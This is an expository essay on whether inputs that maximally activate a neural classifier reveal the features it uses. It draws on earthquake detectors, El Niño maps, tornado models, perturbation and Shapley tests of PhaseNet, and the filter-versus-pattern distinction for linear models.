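# Does an input that maximally activates a classifier show the features it uses, or only what it would accept?

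## What a maximally activating input is and what it is asked to show

Activation maximization is a way of studying a trained neural network by searching for the input that most strongly activates one part of it. The researcher keeps the network fixed and adjusts the input in small steps until the chosen output stops rising. The result is an image for an image classifier and a waveform for an earthquake detector. Geoscientists call the procedure backward optimization. Many researchers take the optimized input to show the evidence the network relies on. This interpretation is disputable because a network can respond strongly to inputs unlike anything in its training data, and its response to them may reveal little about how it handles ordinary inputs.

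### Running a classifier in reverse

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each of several classes. *Tackling earthquake detection problem using 1D Convolutional Neural Networks* (Majstorović, Giffard-Roisin and Poli, 2021) describes a neural network that classifies short seismic recordings as earthquakes or noise. Each recording has three components of ground motion with 500 samples each, so the network receives 1,500 numbers. Such a network passes its input through layers of multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. Training sets the multipliers, which are called weights.

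A typical classifier ends with one raw score per class, the logit, written here as $s_c(x)$ for class $c$ and input $x$. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp s_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp s_k(x)}$$

For any recording, we can also compute how fast the earthquake logit changes when any one of the 1,500 numbers increases slightly. Together, these 1,500 rates are the gradient of the logit with respect to the input. Training uses the same calculus, but takes the gradient with respect to the weights and changes those instead.

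Activation maximization follows the input gradient uphill. Its target is

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in C} s_c(x)$$

where $C$, the constraint set, holds the inputs among which the search may choose. The steps are much the same in the seismic work and in the survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*:

1. Freeze the weights at the values that training gave them.
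2. Choose a starting input $x_0$: all zeros, random noise or a real example.
3. Run it through the network and compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input.
4. Take a small step in that direction, $x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \partial s_c / \partial x_t$, and if the result has left the constraint set, bring it back, for instance by rescaling it to the permitted energy.
5. Repeat until the score levels off, passes a threshold or has used up a fixed number of steps.

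The score usually has many separate peaks, so the procedure guarantees at best a local one. In the seismic version, Majstorović and colleagues set a target output, 1 for an earthquake or 0 for noise, and reduce the gap between the target and the actual output until the loss converges, rather than pushing a score upward without limit. This loss flattens as the output nears the target, so the search can stop at the first waveform that brings the output close to 1, even if the underlying score could go much higher.

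### Four choices that shape the result

Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of three measurements, with weights 3, 1 and 0.1. If $C$ contains all inputs of a given total energy, the optimized input is proportional to the weights, so its third measurement is only a thirtieth of its first. If $C$ instead allows each measurement to range independently from −1 to 1, the optimized input for the same classifier is (1, 1, 1), and the third measurement looks as important as the first. Without any constraint, the score has no maximum.

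A regularizer, a penalty subtracted from the score, has a similar but gentler effect. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximized $s_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$, which discourages large pixel values. Others penalize total variation, the amount by which neighbouring pixels differ, or blur the image at each step. These methods are still in use; *SALVE* (2025), for example, subtracts both an energy penalty and a total-variation penalty when it visualizes features extracted from inside a network. However, a penalty on fine detail also suppresses detail that the network legitimately responds to, such as edges. Researchers can go further and add a data prior, a model of what real inputs look like, but this makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture came from the classifier and which from the prior.

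The starting point matters whenever the score has more than one peak. In the first experiments with the method, reported in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern. That held for handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural image patches of 12 by 12, but not for patches of 20 by 20. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that a search starting from a real image may stop at an adversarial example, such as a barely altered school bus that the network labels an ostrich. Without a regularizer, the same search from random noise often produces unrecognizable high-frequency patterns.

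Activation maximization can target either a class's logit or its probability. In a two-class detector, the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. An earthquake logit of 12 against a noise logit of 2 gives a probability of 99.995%, and so does 2 against −8. Maximizing the probability may therefore yield a waveform that is merely very unlike noise. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit for this reason, and reported that images optimized for probability were not visually prominent. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, repeat the argument for current architectures. However, an image optimized for the "hartebeest" logit is likely to raise the "impala" logit too, since the two antelopes look alike, in which case it does not show what sets hartebeests apart.

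Some applications can tolerate these limitations because they never examine the input itself, and so make a weaker claim than those that interpret it. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) records only how high the logit climbs in a fixed number of steps, and uses this as a proxy for how much a model has learned about a class.

### What researchers said it would show

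Before 2009, the obvious way to characterize a unit inside a network was to run a dataset through it and keep the examples with the strongest response. Erhan and colleagues objected that it was unclear how many examples to keep and hard to tell which part of an example had mattered. Searching the whole input space for the pattern that maximizes the unit's response avoids both problems. They suggested that this pattern could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing".

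Their evidence was that different random starts led to similar synthetic patterns, and that the pattern optimized for one unit mostly left the other units inactive. They also noticed that the results looked more like parts of images than whole ones. Forcing the pixel values to stay within the range of real digits made the results worse, so they dropped the restriction, reasoning that they wanted something like a filter and a filter need not be a possible image. When the method was introduced, then, nobody presented the optimized input as an example of the data.

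Simonyan and colleagues moved the method to the output layer of a classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Each unit there represents a named class, such as a breed of dog, so they made a larger claim, that the optimized image visualizes "the notion of the class, captured by a ConvNet" (a convolutional network, the standard image classifier of the time).

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) makes the boldest claim for maximally activating inputs. It says that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes", and its abstract promises "idealized examples of what the network is trying to find". There is a good argument for this. Suppose a unit responds strongly to photographs of birds on branches. The photographs cannot settle whether the bird or the branch is responsible. A search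 that starts from noise should add a branch only if branches raise the unit's activation, so if it produces a bird alone, the branch probably did not contribute to the response.

The argument establishes that whatever the search adds to an image tends to raise that image's score, but leaves open whether the same thing raises the score of photographs. Olah and colleagues reported that without a regularizer, noisy patterns that do not occur in real life dominate the image. As regularization gets stronger, they explained, the images connect more closely to real use but are more likely to reflect misleading correlations. They also warned that a single optimized image may show only one facet of what a unit responds to. One of their images suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads, but a more varied set suggested that the unit responded to fur texture in general.

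Researchers still have ambitious aims for these inputs, despite the caveats. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) write that their improved method can "decode which information the network uses". In seismology, *Interpreting convolutional neural network decision for earthquake detection with feature map visualization* seeks "the optimal earthquake signal according to a CNN".

### An early warning

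Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tried to make recognizable images and mostly failed. They took two networks, one trained on handwritten digits and one on 1.3 million photographs, and used an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly mutated images and kept any that beat the previous best score for some class. Mutating individual pixels for fewer than 50 generations produced static that the digit network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The photograph network was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had reached 99%. When the algorithm built images from regular shapes and repetitions instead of separate pixels, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent on the class probability, which is activation maximization in the strict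 sense, also reached 99.99% with mostly unrecognizable images.

Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier needs to learn only the boundaries between classes. In a space with many thousands of dimensions, the region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part the training examples occupy, so an input can lie deep inside the "starfish" region and far from every starfish photograph. Adding the fooling images to the training set as a separate class did not protect the digit network, even after 15 rounds. It did help the photograph network, whose median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this was because artificial patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

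Yet the images had some features of their target classes. The starfish image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the baseball image had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one motif, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that their evolutionary algorithm had found features that distinguish one class from the others, and they proposed it as a new way to visualize what networks learn. So the same images served as evidence that networks accept nonsense and as evidence of the features they had learned. The deletion test doesn't establish which reading is right, because it altered synthetic images. Testing whether the network relies on red stitching to classify photographs of baseballs would require removing the stitching from photographs.

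### Used and accepted

A feature is *used* if changing it in real inputs, while holding everything else as fixed as possible, changes the classifier's output. The new value must also occur in real inputs; otherwise, any oddity the network might respond to would count as used. An input is *accepted* if the classifier gives it a high score for the class, whether or not such an input could ever occur.

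The definition of use is counterfactual in the sense of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). It concerns how the output observed for a given input would have differed under an intervention, other factors being equal. It describes the classifier, not the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* that a change in a model's prediction reveals a direct cause of the real outcome only under further conditions. An earthquake detector may well use the background hum of a station near a fault, though the hum causes no earthquakes.

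A small invented example shows how far use and acceptance can diverge. Let a detector reduce each recording to two measurements, $a$ and $b$, and compute

$$s = a + 5\max(0,\, b - 3)$$

In real recordings $a$ runs from 0 for noise to 10 for a strong earthquake, while $b$ never exceeds 1. The score equals $a$ on all of them, so the detector uses $a$ and not $b$. Now maximize the score over inputs with $a^2 + b^2 = 100$. The maximum lies near $a = 2$, $b = 9.8$, with a score of about 36, more than three times that of any real earthquake. This input consists almost entirely of the measurement the detector does not use. Training never corrected the response to large values of $b$ because no training example had one. The result also depends on where the search starts. If it starts near a real earthquake, with $a$ positive and $b$ small, the score does not change with $b$ there, so the search settles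 at $a = 10$, $b = 0$, which happens to show correctly what the detector uses.

A detector can also use a feature without accepting every input that contains it. A recording can contain a sharp first arrival, which the detector uses, and still score low because machinery noise outweighs it. If the detector uses that noise as evidence against an earthquake, gradient ascent will remove it, so the optimized waveform will show no visible trace of the noise even though it decides many real cases.

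An attribution method assigns each part of one real input a share in the output. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with activation maximization, which is meant to explain a unit's general sensitivity. An early attribution method, the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, shows the magnitude of the gradient of the class score at each pixel of a given photograph. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the map and the energy-limited optimized input show the same weights, except that the map omits their signs. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input, and the two can disagree. In seismology, *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* (2025) describes attribution plots that highlight a burst of high-frequency energy at the arrival of the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave. Attribution has the advantage of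 using real recordings, but a highlighted segment is only a candidate for what the classifier uses until someone alters it and measures the output again.

Cutting something out of a recording for such a perturbation test can leave a waveform that is out-of-distribution, meaning very unlikely under the process that produced the training data. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) therefore requires that whatever replaces the deleted part of an image both remove the information and keep the image close to the data.

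Any given feature can then turn out in one of four ways when someone sets an optimized input beside real data:

- The optimized input shows a feature that the classifier uses and that is visible in real examples of the class. This is what most readers of such pictures assume.
- It shows something that the classifier uses but that no real example of the class displays. A detector might subtract one channel from another to cancel noise common to both. Its optimal waveform would then have the two channels moving in opposite directions, even if they never do so in an earthquake.
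- It shows something that the classifier accepts but never uses, like the measurement $b$ above.
- It omits something that the classifier uses, such as a second facet of the class or a feature that counts against it.

A single image can combine several of these cases. In the evolved starfish image, the orange may be a feature the network uses on photographs, while the repetition of a motif may be something it merely accepts. The image also lacks the starfish's outline, which the network may also use.

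## The optimal waveforms of earthquake detectors

Earthquake detectors are useful for comparing optimized inputs with real data because seismologists knew what an earthquake looks like on a recording before anyone trained a network to find one. P waves arrive first, compressing and stretching the ground along their direction of travel. S waves shear the ground from side to side, travel at roughly 60% of the speed of P waves and usually carry more energy. The coda is the fading tail of waves that have scattered off irregularities in the rock. We can therefore check whether an optimal waveform has a first arrival, a stronger second arrival and a tail, in that order and at plausible frequencies.

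### A detector for a single station

The central case is *Interpreting convolutional neural network decision for earthquake detection with feature map visualization*, which Majstorović and colleagues published in *Geophysical Journal International* in 2022. Their network classifies 25-second recordings from single stations, each with east–west, north–south and vertical components. Each component has 500 samples, or 20 per second, which is too few to represent frequencies above 10 Hz. An optimal waveform for this network therefore cannot contain higher frequencies, even though they might help in recognizing nearby earthquakes.

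The training data consisted of 65,000 earthquake recordings and 65,000 noise recordings. The earthquakes ranged from local to teleseismic (thousands of kilometres away), with a focus on local and regional ones. The researchers normalized the recordings but did not filter them, so the network had to learn from earthquakes mixed with other vibrations at the station. For their earlier detector work, *Extending near fault earthquakes catalogs using convolutional neural network and single-station waveforms*, Majstorović, Giffard-Roisin and Poli (2020) used three decades of recordings from AQU, a station near L'Aquila in central Italy. Thorossian (2026), in *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation*, describes the risk that a network trained on few stations may come to depend on a station's spectral "fingerprint" instead of properties of the earthquakes. An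 optimal waveform would not show which of the two it reflects.

The network is small, with about 36,000 adjustable parameters. Its first layer slides 32 filters, each three samples long, along the recording. Further layers do the same to progressively shorter summaries, from 251 positions down to 4, and fully connected layers turn the last summary into a decision. The network classifies 97% of recordings correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, since the two classes are equally large. As the researchers note, it must therefore extract something relevant from the recordings, but accuracy alone doesn't show what.

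### The search for an optimal earthquake

Majstorović and colleagues started activation maximization from zeros, random values or a real recording, and ran it until the detector's output was close to 1, the target for an earthquake. They don't mention limiting the waveform's energy or penalizing noisy or jagged shapes.

The result is one of a great many inputs that the detector would accept. Requiring the output to equal 0.99, for example, puts one equation on 1,500 unknowns, which typically leaves a 1,499-dimensional surface of solutions. Where the search ends on that surface depends on the path it takes. Calling the resulting waveform "optimal" overstates the result, since a different one might score just as well or better.

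The starting point therefore affects how much we can conclude from a resemblance to real earthquakes. If the search starts from a real earthquake that the network already scores at 0.99, the loss is close to zero, so the recording barely changes and still looks like an earthquake. Starting from zeros is a fairer test, since any resemblance to an earthquake must then come from the network. If the search starts from a real noise recording, the difference between start and finish shows a change that was enough to make the network classify noise as an earthquake.

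The variety of the training data creates another difficulty. As a rule of thumb, the S wave falls behind the P wave by one second for every 8 km between the earthquake and the station. Beyond about 200 km, the gap exceeds 25 seconds, which is too long for one window to contain both arrivals. The earthquake class therefore includes recordings with both waves and recordings with only one. The network also had to recognize earthquakes without information about their position in the window. If it responds to an arrival near the beginning and to another near the end, a search can raise the output by adding both, even if no single earthquake would produce that combination.

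Majstorović and colleagues plotted the optimal waveform for each of the three components, along with its frequency spectrum. Their slides and abstracts don't include measurements of how closely these waveforms match real earthquakes in shape, amplitude or frequency content. They also don't show whether a P-like arrival comes before an S-like one, or how much the waveform depends on the starting input. We can therefore compare the waveforms with real recordings only through the general conclusions that the researchers drew from all their methods together. In *Interpreting convolutional neural network decision for earthquake detection with feature map visualization*, they connect some aspects of the network's decisions to clear physical characteristics, including frequency content and the P and S waves. They also stress how much the network's detections differ from those of a human analyst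 or of STA/LTA, a standard trigger that compares the average amplitude over a short interval with the average over a longer one.

Majstorović and colleagues point out that training is partly random, so repeating it on the same data with the same settings produces different weights. Some details of an optimal waveform may therefore be specific to one trained copy of the detector. Training several copies and computing an optimal waveform for each would show which details recur.

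### Tracing the output back through real recordings

The researchers also used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts from a real earthquake recording. The recording passes through the network once. The method then takes the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until every sample of the recording has a share. The rule for passing relevance from unit $j$ to unit $i$ in the layer below is

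$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( (1+\beta)\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right) R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, the plus and minus signs mark positive and negative contributions, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their totals. Suppose three units contribute 6, 2 and −3 to a unit whose relevance is 5. With $\beta = 0$, the rule ignores the negative contribution and divides the 5 in the ratio 6 to 2, so the three units receive 3.75, 1.25 and 0. These values still add up to 5, but they don't show that the third unit lowered the score. Majstorović and colleagues used this setting for the relevance plots they presented, so the plots cannot show evidence against an earthquake.

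The researchers reported in a 2021 conference abstract, *Interpreting convolutional neural network decision for earthquake detection with backward optimisation*, that relevance was highest on the S wave and next highest on the P wave. The network made little use of the interval before the P wave and ignored the coda. In *Post hoc visual interpretation of convolutional neural network model for earthquake detection*, Majstorović, Giffard-Roisin and Poli (2022) emphasize that the high values fell on the earthquake even though nobody had given the network its position. This is reassuring in one respect, because high relevance in the seconds before the P wave would have suggested that the detector depended on an accident of how the researchers had assembled the data.

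It is less clear that the network recognizes S waves as such. The abstract describes the most relevant part of the recording as the part with the most energy. If a crude detector added up the absolute amplitude of all the samples and reported an earthquake when the total was large, relevance propagation would divide its output in proportion to amplitude. The S wave would again rank first, the P wave second and the quiet interval before the P wave last. The neglect of the coda is evidence against so crude a detector, because the early coda is often well above the background noise and should receive a fair share of the relevance. One could separate the two explanations by shrinking the S wave to the size of the P wave in real recordings and checking whether the output falls.

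The ranking of the two waves also varies between studies. *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* examined PhaseNet, a widely used network that marks the arrival times of P and S waves. Grad-CAM, which weights the activity in a late layer by its gradient, showed the strongest response around the P arrival in a clear recording and a weaker one at the S arrival. The two results don't contradict each other, because PhaseNet learned a different task from different data and Grad-CAM is a different method. But neither study shows that neural networks in general detect earthquakes mainly by their S waves.

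In *Explainable AI for transparent seismic signal classification*, Jiang, Stankovic and colleagues (2024) object that visualization maps leave out the parts of a signal that count against a class. Relevance propagation can include these parts if $\beta$ is above zero. It can also help explain errors, where evidence against the correct class matters most. In *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection*, Jiang's group applied the method to a microseismic classifier. They traced a false alarm to a brief spike of noise, and a missed event to the absence of the frequencies that the model normally responded to.

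### Where the two methods agree

The optimal waveform and the relevance maps both seem to show that the P and S waves matter, but they match only at this general level. The match would be closer if, for example, a search starting from zeros produced two arrivals with a realistic gap between them and no coda. Even that would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because both methods use the same frozen weights and neither tests the effect of changing a real recording. Relevance propagation is also limited to what the recording contains, so if the optimal waveform included a pattern that never occurs in earthquakes, no relevance map of a real earthquake could confirm it or rule it out.

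A report on a single detector can refute a general claim about optimal waveforms. If the optimal waveform of a 97%-accurate detector looked nothing like an earthquake, it would refute the idea that accurate detectors always have realistic optima. (There are mathematical reasons to expect such cases, even when the detector handles all real recordings correctly.) A realistic waveform would refute the opposite idea, that these searches always produce unrealistic ones. Neither result would show how common it is among detectors, or whether the visible features influence decisions about real earthquakes. A case report is more useful for suggesting features to test, such as a frequency band in which the optimal waveform is unusually strong.

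### Temperature maps with a known pattern

Climate research offers a more complete comparison with real data. Toms (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, trained a network to tell El Niño from La Niña, the warm and cold phases of an oscillation in the tropical Pacific. Each input was a global map of one month's sea-surface temperatures, given as departures from normal. The network, which had two hidden layers of eight units each, classified all 654 training maps and all 168 test maps correctly, whereas linear regression was 81.5% accurate.

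Toms started from a map of zeros and optimized it for El Niño. The result resembled the average of 337 real El Niño months in pattern and magnitude, particularly in the tropical Pacific. Starting from random noise produced the same pattern. Outside the tropical Pacific, such as in the Atlantic, some anomalies had the wrong size or even the wrong sign. Relevance maps averaged over the same El Niño months showed little relevance in those regions, so the optimized map was most realistic where the network's decisions were most sensitive to the data.

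This is a success, but the design of the network made it likely. The gradient with respect to the map is always a weighted sum of eight patterns, which are the weights connecting the map to each of the eight first-layer units. A search that starts from zeros can therefore produce only combinations of those eight patterns, even though the map has thousands of grid cells. The patterns are largely weighted sums of real temperature maps, because every training step adds multiples of the training maps to the weights. Toms also imposed a strong penalty on large first-layer weights, which shrinks whatever remains of their random initial values. The seismic detector has no comparable safeguard, because its first-layer filters are only three samples long and a search can assemble them into waveforms that resemble no combination of whole recordings.

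Toms also discusses another limitation of the optimized map, which is that it blends El Niño events centred in the eastern Pacific with those centred in the central Pacific. Relevance propagation separated the two types, giving higher relevance to the eastern Pacific for eastern events and to the central Pacific for central events. Near and distant earthquakes pose the same problem for an optimal waveform, but researchers already knew about both types of El Niño and could recognize the blend.

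Toms then tried a harder task, predicting whether temperatures at a point on the west coast of North America would be above or below normal. The network was right 67% of the time at a lead time of 60 days. Both methods highlighted the tropical and North Pacific, which earlier research had identified as sources of predictability. When the temperatures and the ocean map were from the same time, the network's results mainly highlighted the North Pacific, while regression still emphasized the tropics. Toms favours the network's result because the network was more accurate. That is reasonable support, but it does not guarantee that every region in the network's optimized map contributed to the improvement.

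*Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network* (2020) starts from real observations instead. The researchers trained networks on climate simulations to identify the year of a temperature or precipitation map. They then adjusted maps of real observations until the network gave the correct year, and used the adjustments to infer how the simulations differ from the real climate. They describe the adjustments as the minimum change necessary. Gradient descent tends to stay near its starting point, but unless the loss also penalizes the size of the change, it may not find the smallest change that works. An adjustment may reflect a quirk of the network as well as a bias in the simulations.

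In other fields, optimized inputs have been harder to read. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) warns that they are unrealistic and may be difficult to interpret, particularly for brain images. It suggests viewing them alongside the real inputs that produce the strongest responses.

### Storms with physical limits

Tornado researchers have tried to make optimized inputs more realistic by building physical limits into the search. Lagerquist, McGovern and Gagne (2020), in *Using Machine Learning and Model Interpretation and Visualization Techniques to Gain Physical Insights in Atmospheric Science*, trained a network on about 170,000 examples of thunderstorms, 2.83% of which produced a tornado within the next hour. Each example combined three-dimensional radar images with a sounding, a vertical profile of temperature, humidity and wind. Their search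 minimized the following loss:

$$J = (p - p^*)^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert X - X_0 \rVert^2 + \lambda_m \sum_j \left( \lVert \max(X_j^{\min} - X_j,\, 0) \rVert^2 + \lVert \max(X_j - X_j^{\max},\, 0) \rVert^2 \right)$$

The first term pulls the predicted tornado probability $p$ towards the desired value $p^*$. The second penalizes departures from the original storm $X_0$, so this method is more likely than the climate study's to find small changes. The remaining terms penalize variables outside their permitted ranges, such as a relative humidity above 100%.

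Lagerquist and colleagues applied the method to the 100 tornadic storms that the network had scored highest, and ran it in the direction of *less* tornado risk. The average probability fell from 99.2% to 6.9%. The altered storms had weaker precipitation, rotation and turbulence in their cores, and more of all three in the surrounding area, so they stood out less from their surroundings. Meteorologists would expect a weaker, less isolated storm to be less dangerous. Without the constraints, the altered soundings had abrupt jumps in temperature and dewpoint that do not occur in the atmosphere. The constraints helped, although the researchers say that they do not fully solve the problem. One reason may be that limits on individual values cannot rule out an implausible combination of permitted ones. (Researchers have since turned to models that learn from data what a realistic input looks like.)

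This experiment starts from real storms and records how the output changes, so it comes closer than a search from zeros to showing which features the network uses. But it changes the core, the surroundings and the sounding all at once, and weakening the rotation alone might have lowered the probability almost as far. The published images are also averages over 100 storms, which tends to hide odd changes that occur in only a few of them.

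Lagerquist and colleagues also compared their gradient maps with maps from an untrained edge-detection filter. After rescaling, only 20% of the values differed significantly, mostly at a height of 2 km. Higher up, the untrained filter mostly reproduced the shape of the map, though not its raw values. A map can therefore highlight the meteorologically sensible part of a storm partly because that part has sharp outlines. Someone could run a similar check on the seismic relevance maps by randomizing the detector's weights and seeing whether the S wave still stands out.

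### Altering real seismograms

The direct way to find out whether a detector uses a feature is to change that feature in real recordings. Thorossian gives a general formula for such perturbation tests:

$$\Delta(\delta) = \ell\big(f_\theta(T_\delta(x)),\, \hat{y}\big) - \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, \hat{y}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a recording, $f_\theta$ the detector and $\hat{y}$ a label, such as "earthquake". $T_\delta$ alters the recording, for instance by removing a frequency band, masking an interval or rotating the components, and $\ell$ is the loss. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, and removing the band between 2 and 4 Hz lowers the earthquake probability from 0.98 to 0.40. The loss rises from 0.02 to 0.92, so $\Delta$ is 0.90. If removing an equally wide band elsewhere leaves the probability at 0.97, $\Delta$ is only 0.01, and the difference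 is good evidence that the detector uses energy between 2 and 4 Hz.

An optimal waveform can supply the hypothesis for a test like this. If its spectrum peaks at 3 Hz, the test shows whether that peak matters when the detector classifies real earthquakes. Thorossian's paper is a survey and does not run such a test. *Explainable AI for Seismology* compares perturbation-based and gradient-based attribution maps for a one-dimensional network that detects earthquake phases.

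*Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* reports the most informative results. It used recordings of small earthquakes caused by hydraulic fracturing in British Columbia, replaced whole components of each recording with zeros, and measured how well PhaseNet still separated earthquakes from noise. It measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are real with the share of real events detected.

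| Components left in the recording | Mean F1 score |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.964 |
| Both horizontal components | 0.972 |
| East–west and vertical | 0.966 |
| North–south and vertical | 0.955 |
| North–south only | 0.947 |
| East–west only | 0.945 |
| Vertical only | 0.882 |

Removing the vertical component did not lower the score. The score rose slightly, but by less than it varied between repeated runs with all three components, so the rise is probably noise. Keeping only the vertical component lowered the score considerably. The loss of horizontal motion explains this drop better than the zeros that replaced the missing components. The zeros could have caused errors, since a working sensor never records a perfectly flat line, but recordings with a single horizontal component contain just as many zeros and still scored near 0.95.

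It would be tempting to conclude that PhaseNet does not use the vertical component. The same study shows why that would be wrong. Its researchers ran the network on all eight combinations of present and missing components and calculated each component's Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding that component over every order in which one could add the three. For the vertical component, with $V_{ENZ}$ as the score when the components marked 1 are present, this is

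$$\phi_Z = \tfrac{1}{3}(V_{001} - V_{000}) + \tfrac{1}{6}(V_{101} - V_{100}) + \tfrac{1}{6}(V_{011} - V_{010}) + \tfrac{1}{3}(V_{111} - V_{110})$$

Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.9 if at least one of the three components is present and 0 otherwise. Removing any one component from a full recording would not change the score, yet each would have a Shapley value of 0.3. The average Shapley values measured for PhaseNet's P-wave output are close to this, at 0.31 for east–west, 0.33 for north–south and 0.30 for vertical. Other measurements in the study also indicate that the components can substitute for one another. For example, in more than 80% of recordings, having one horizontal component reduced the value of adding the other.

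The evidence for the study's claim that vertical motion drives PhaseNet's detection of P waves is mixed. The vertical component made the largest contribution in 49.7% of earthquake recordings, more often than either horizontal component, but its average contribution was slightly smaller than theirs. The result for S waves is much clearer and matches what seismologists would expect. The horizontal components contributed 0.36 and 0.33 on average, compared with 0.19 for the vertical.

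Features that can replace each other also make optimal waveforms hard to interpret. If motion on one component is enough to bring a detector's output close to 1, a search can converge with little motion on the others. This would not show that the detector ignores those components in real recordings. To find features that can replace each other, researchers need to remove them in combination.

The Shapley values were also useful for detection. The researchers replaced PhaseNet's usual probability threshold with a threshold on the average size of the Shapley values for both kinds of wave. Missed events fell from 186 to 140 among 4,500 earthquakes, while false alarms rose from 45 to 50 among 4,500 noise recordings. The output's response to missing components therefore contains information about real events that the highest probability alone does not.

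The same researchers also tested PhaseNet by adding noise, which monitoring stations have to cope with anyway. They scaled the noise relative to the original recording and chose a new detection threshold at each level. With random noise at twice the recording's amplitude, the F1 score under the ordinary probability threshold was about 0.79. With the regular hum of pumps, recorded at stations in Spain, it was about 0.66. Under pump noise, the share of detections that were real began to drop sharply when the noise reached about 1.6 times the recording's amplitude. PhaseNet was detecting earthquakes in more recordings that contained none. Unlike the products of an unconstrained search, these inputs resemble what a station beside a pump might record.

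## What the maximum of a function can say about the function

An earthquake detector can be as accurate as its data allow even if the waveform that activates it most looks nothing like an earthquake. We can show this using recordings with just two measurements, for which we can compute the best possible detector, its accuracy and the input that activates it most exactly.

### A detector with two channels

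Suppose an earthquake adds 1 to the first channel of a recording and nothing to the second, so the signal is $\mu = (1, 0)$. Both channels also contain Gaussian noise with an average of zero and the covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entries are nearly as large as the others, so the two channels share most of their noise, as two sensors would if the same traffic shook both. Half of the recordings contain an earthquake. The most accurate detector then adds up the channels with the weights

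$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu \approx (5.24, -4.76)$$

and reports an earthquake if the total exceeds 2.62. This comes close to subtracting the second channel from the first, which removes most of the shared noise and leaves the signal.

The optimized input of a fixed length is again proportional to the weights, because a weighted sum equals $\lVert w \rVert \lVert x \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the input, and this is largest when $\theta = 0$. At length 1, the optimized input is (0.74, −0.67), with 45% of its energy in the second channel, where an earthquake produces no signal.

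The detector uses the second channel, even though that channel carries no information about earthquakes on its own, so the second component is not just an artefact of the search. The detector classifies 87% of recordings correctly. If we set the second channel to zero, its average value, accuracy falls to 68%, which is the best any detector could do with the first channel alone. If we instead shuffle the second channel between recordings, so that each value is real but no longer matches the noise in the first channel, accuracy falls to 64%. Among recordings of one class with the same value in the first channel, the second still varies with a standard deviation of 0.44, which is enough to move the score by about 2.1.

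Whether the optimized input is realistic depends on the length we allow. At length 1, it lies about 1 standard deviation from the average earthquake recording, taking the correlation between the channels into account, and 59% of real earthquake recordings lie farther away. At length 5, it lies about 13.6 standard deviations away, a distance that real earthquake recordings would exceed about once in $10^{40}$ cases. Both inputs point in the same direction and so show the same features. The shorter one would pass a test of realism, yet it could still mislead a seismologist into thinking that earthquakes move the two channels in opposite directions. (A data prior can remove the second component altogether.)

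### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem for brain recordings. It calls a classifier's weights a filter, because they extract the signal from the data. A pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel noise, so a single weight does not show how much of it serves either purpose.

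In one example, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation between its output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92. In another, a classifier detects the brain's response to a stimulus by comparing activity before and after the stimulus. It may give the earlier interval a large weight, even though the response has not yet begun. An earthquake detector that compares the shaking after the P wave with the quiet before it, as STA/LTA does, could likewise give the quiet interval a large weight.

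For a linear model, Haufe and colleagues showed how to turn a filter into a pattern:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(w \cdot x)}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the recordings. Apart from scale, the formula gives the covariance of each channel with the detector's output. In the two-channel example, the first entry is proportional to 1.1 × 5.24 − 4.76, which is 1, and the second to 5.24 − 1.1 × 4.76, which is 0 apart from rounding. These calculations use the noise covariance, but including the variation that earthquakes cause changes only the first entry. The pattern is therefore (1, 0) up to scale, which is the true signal.

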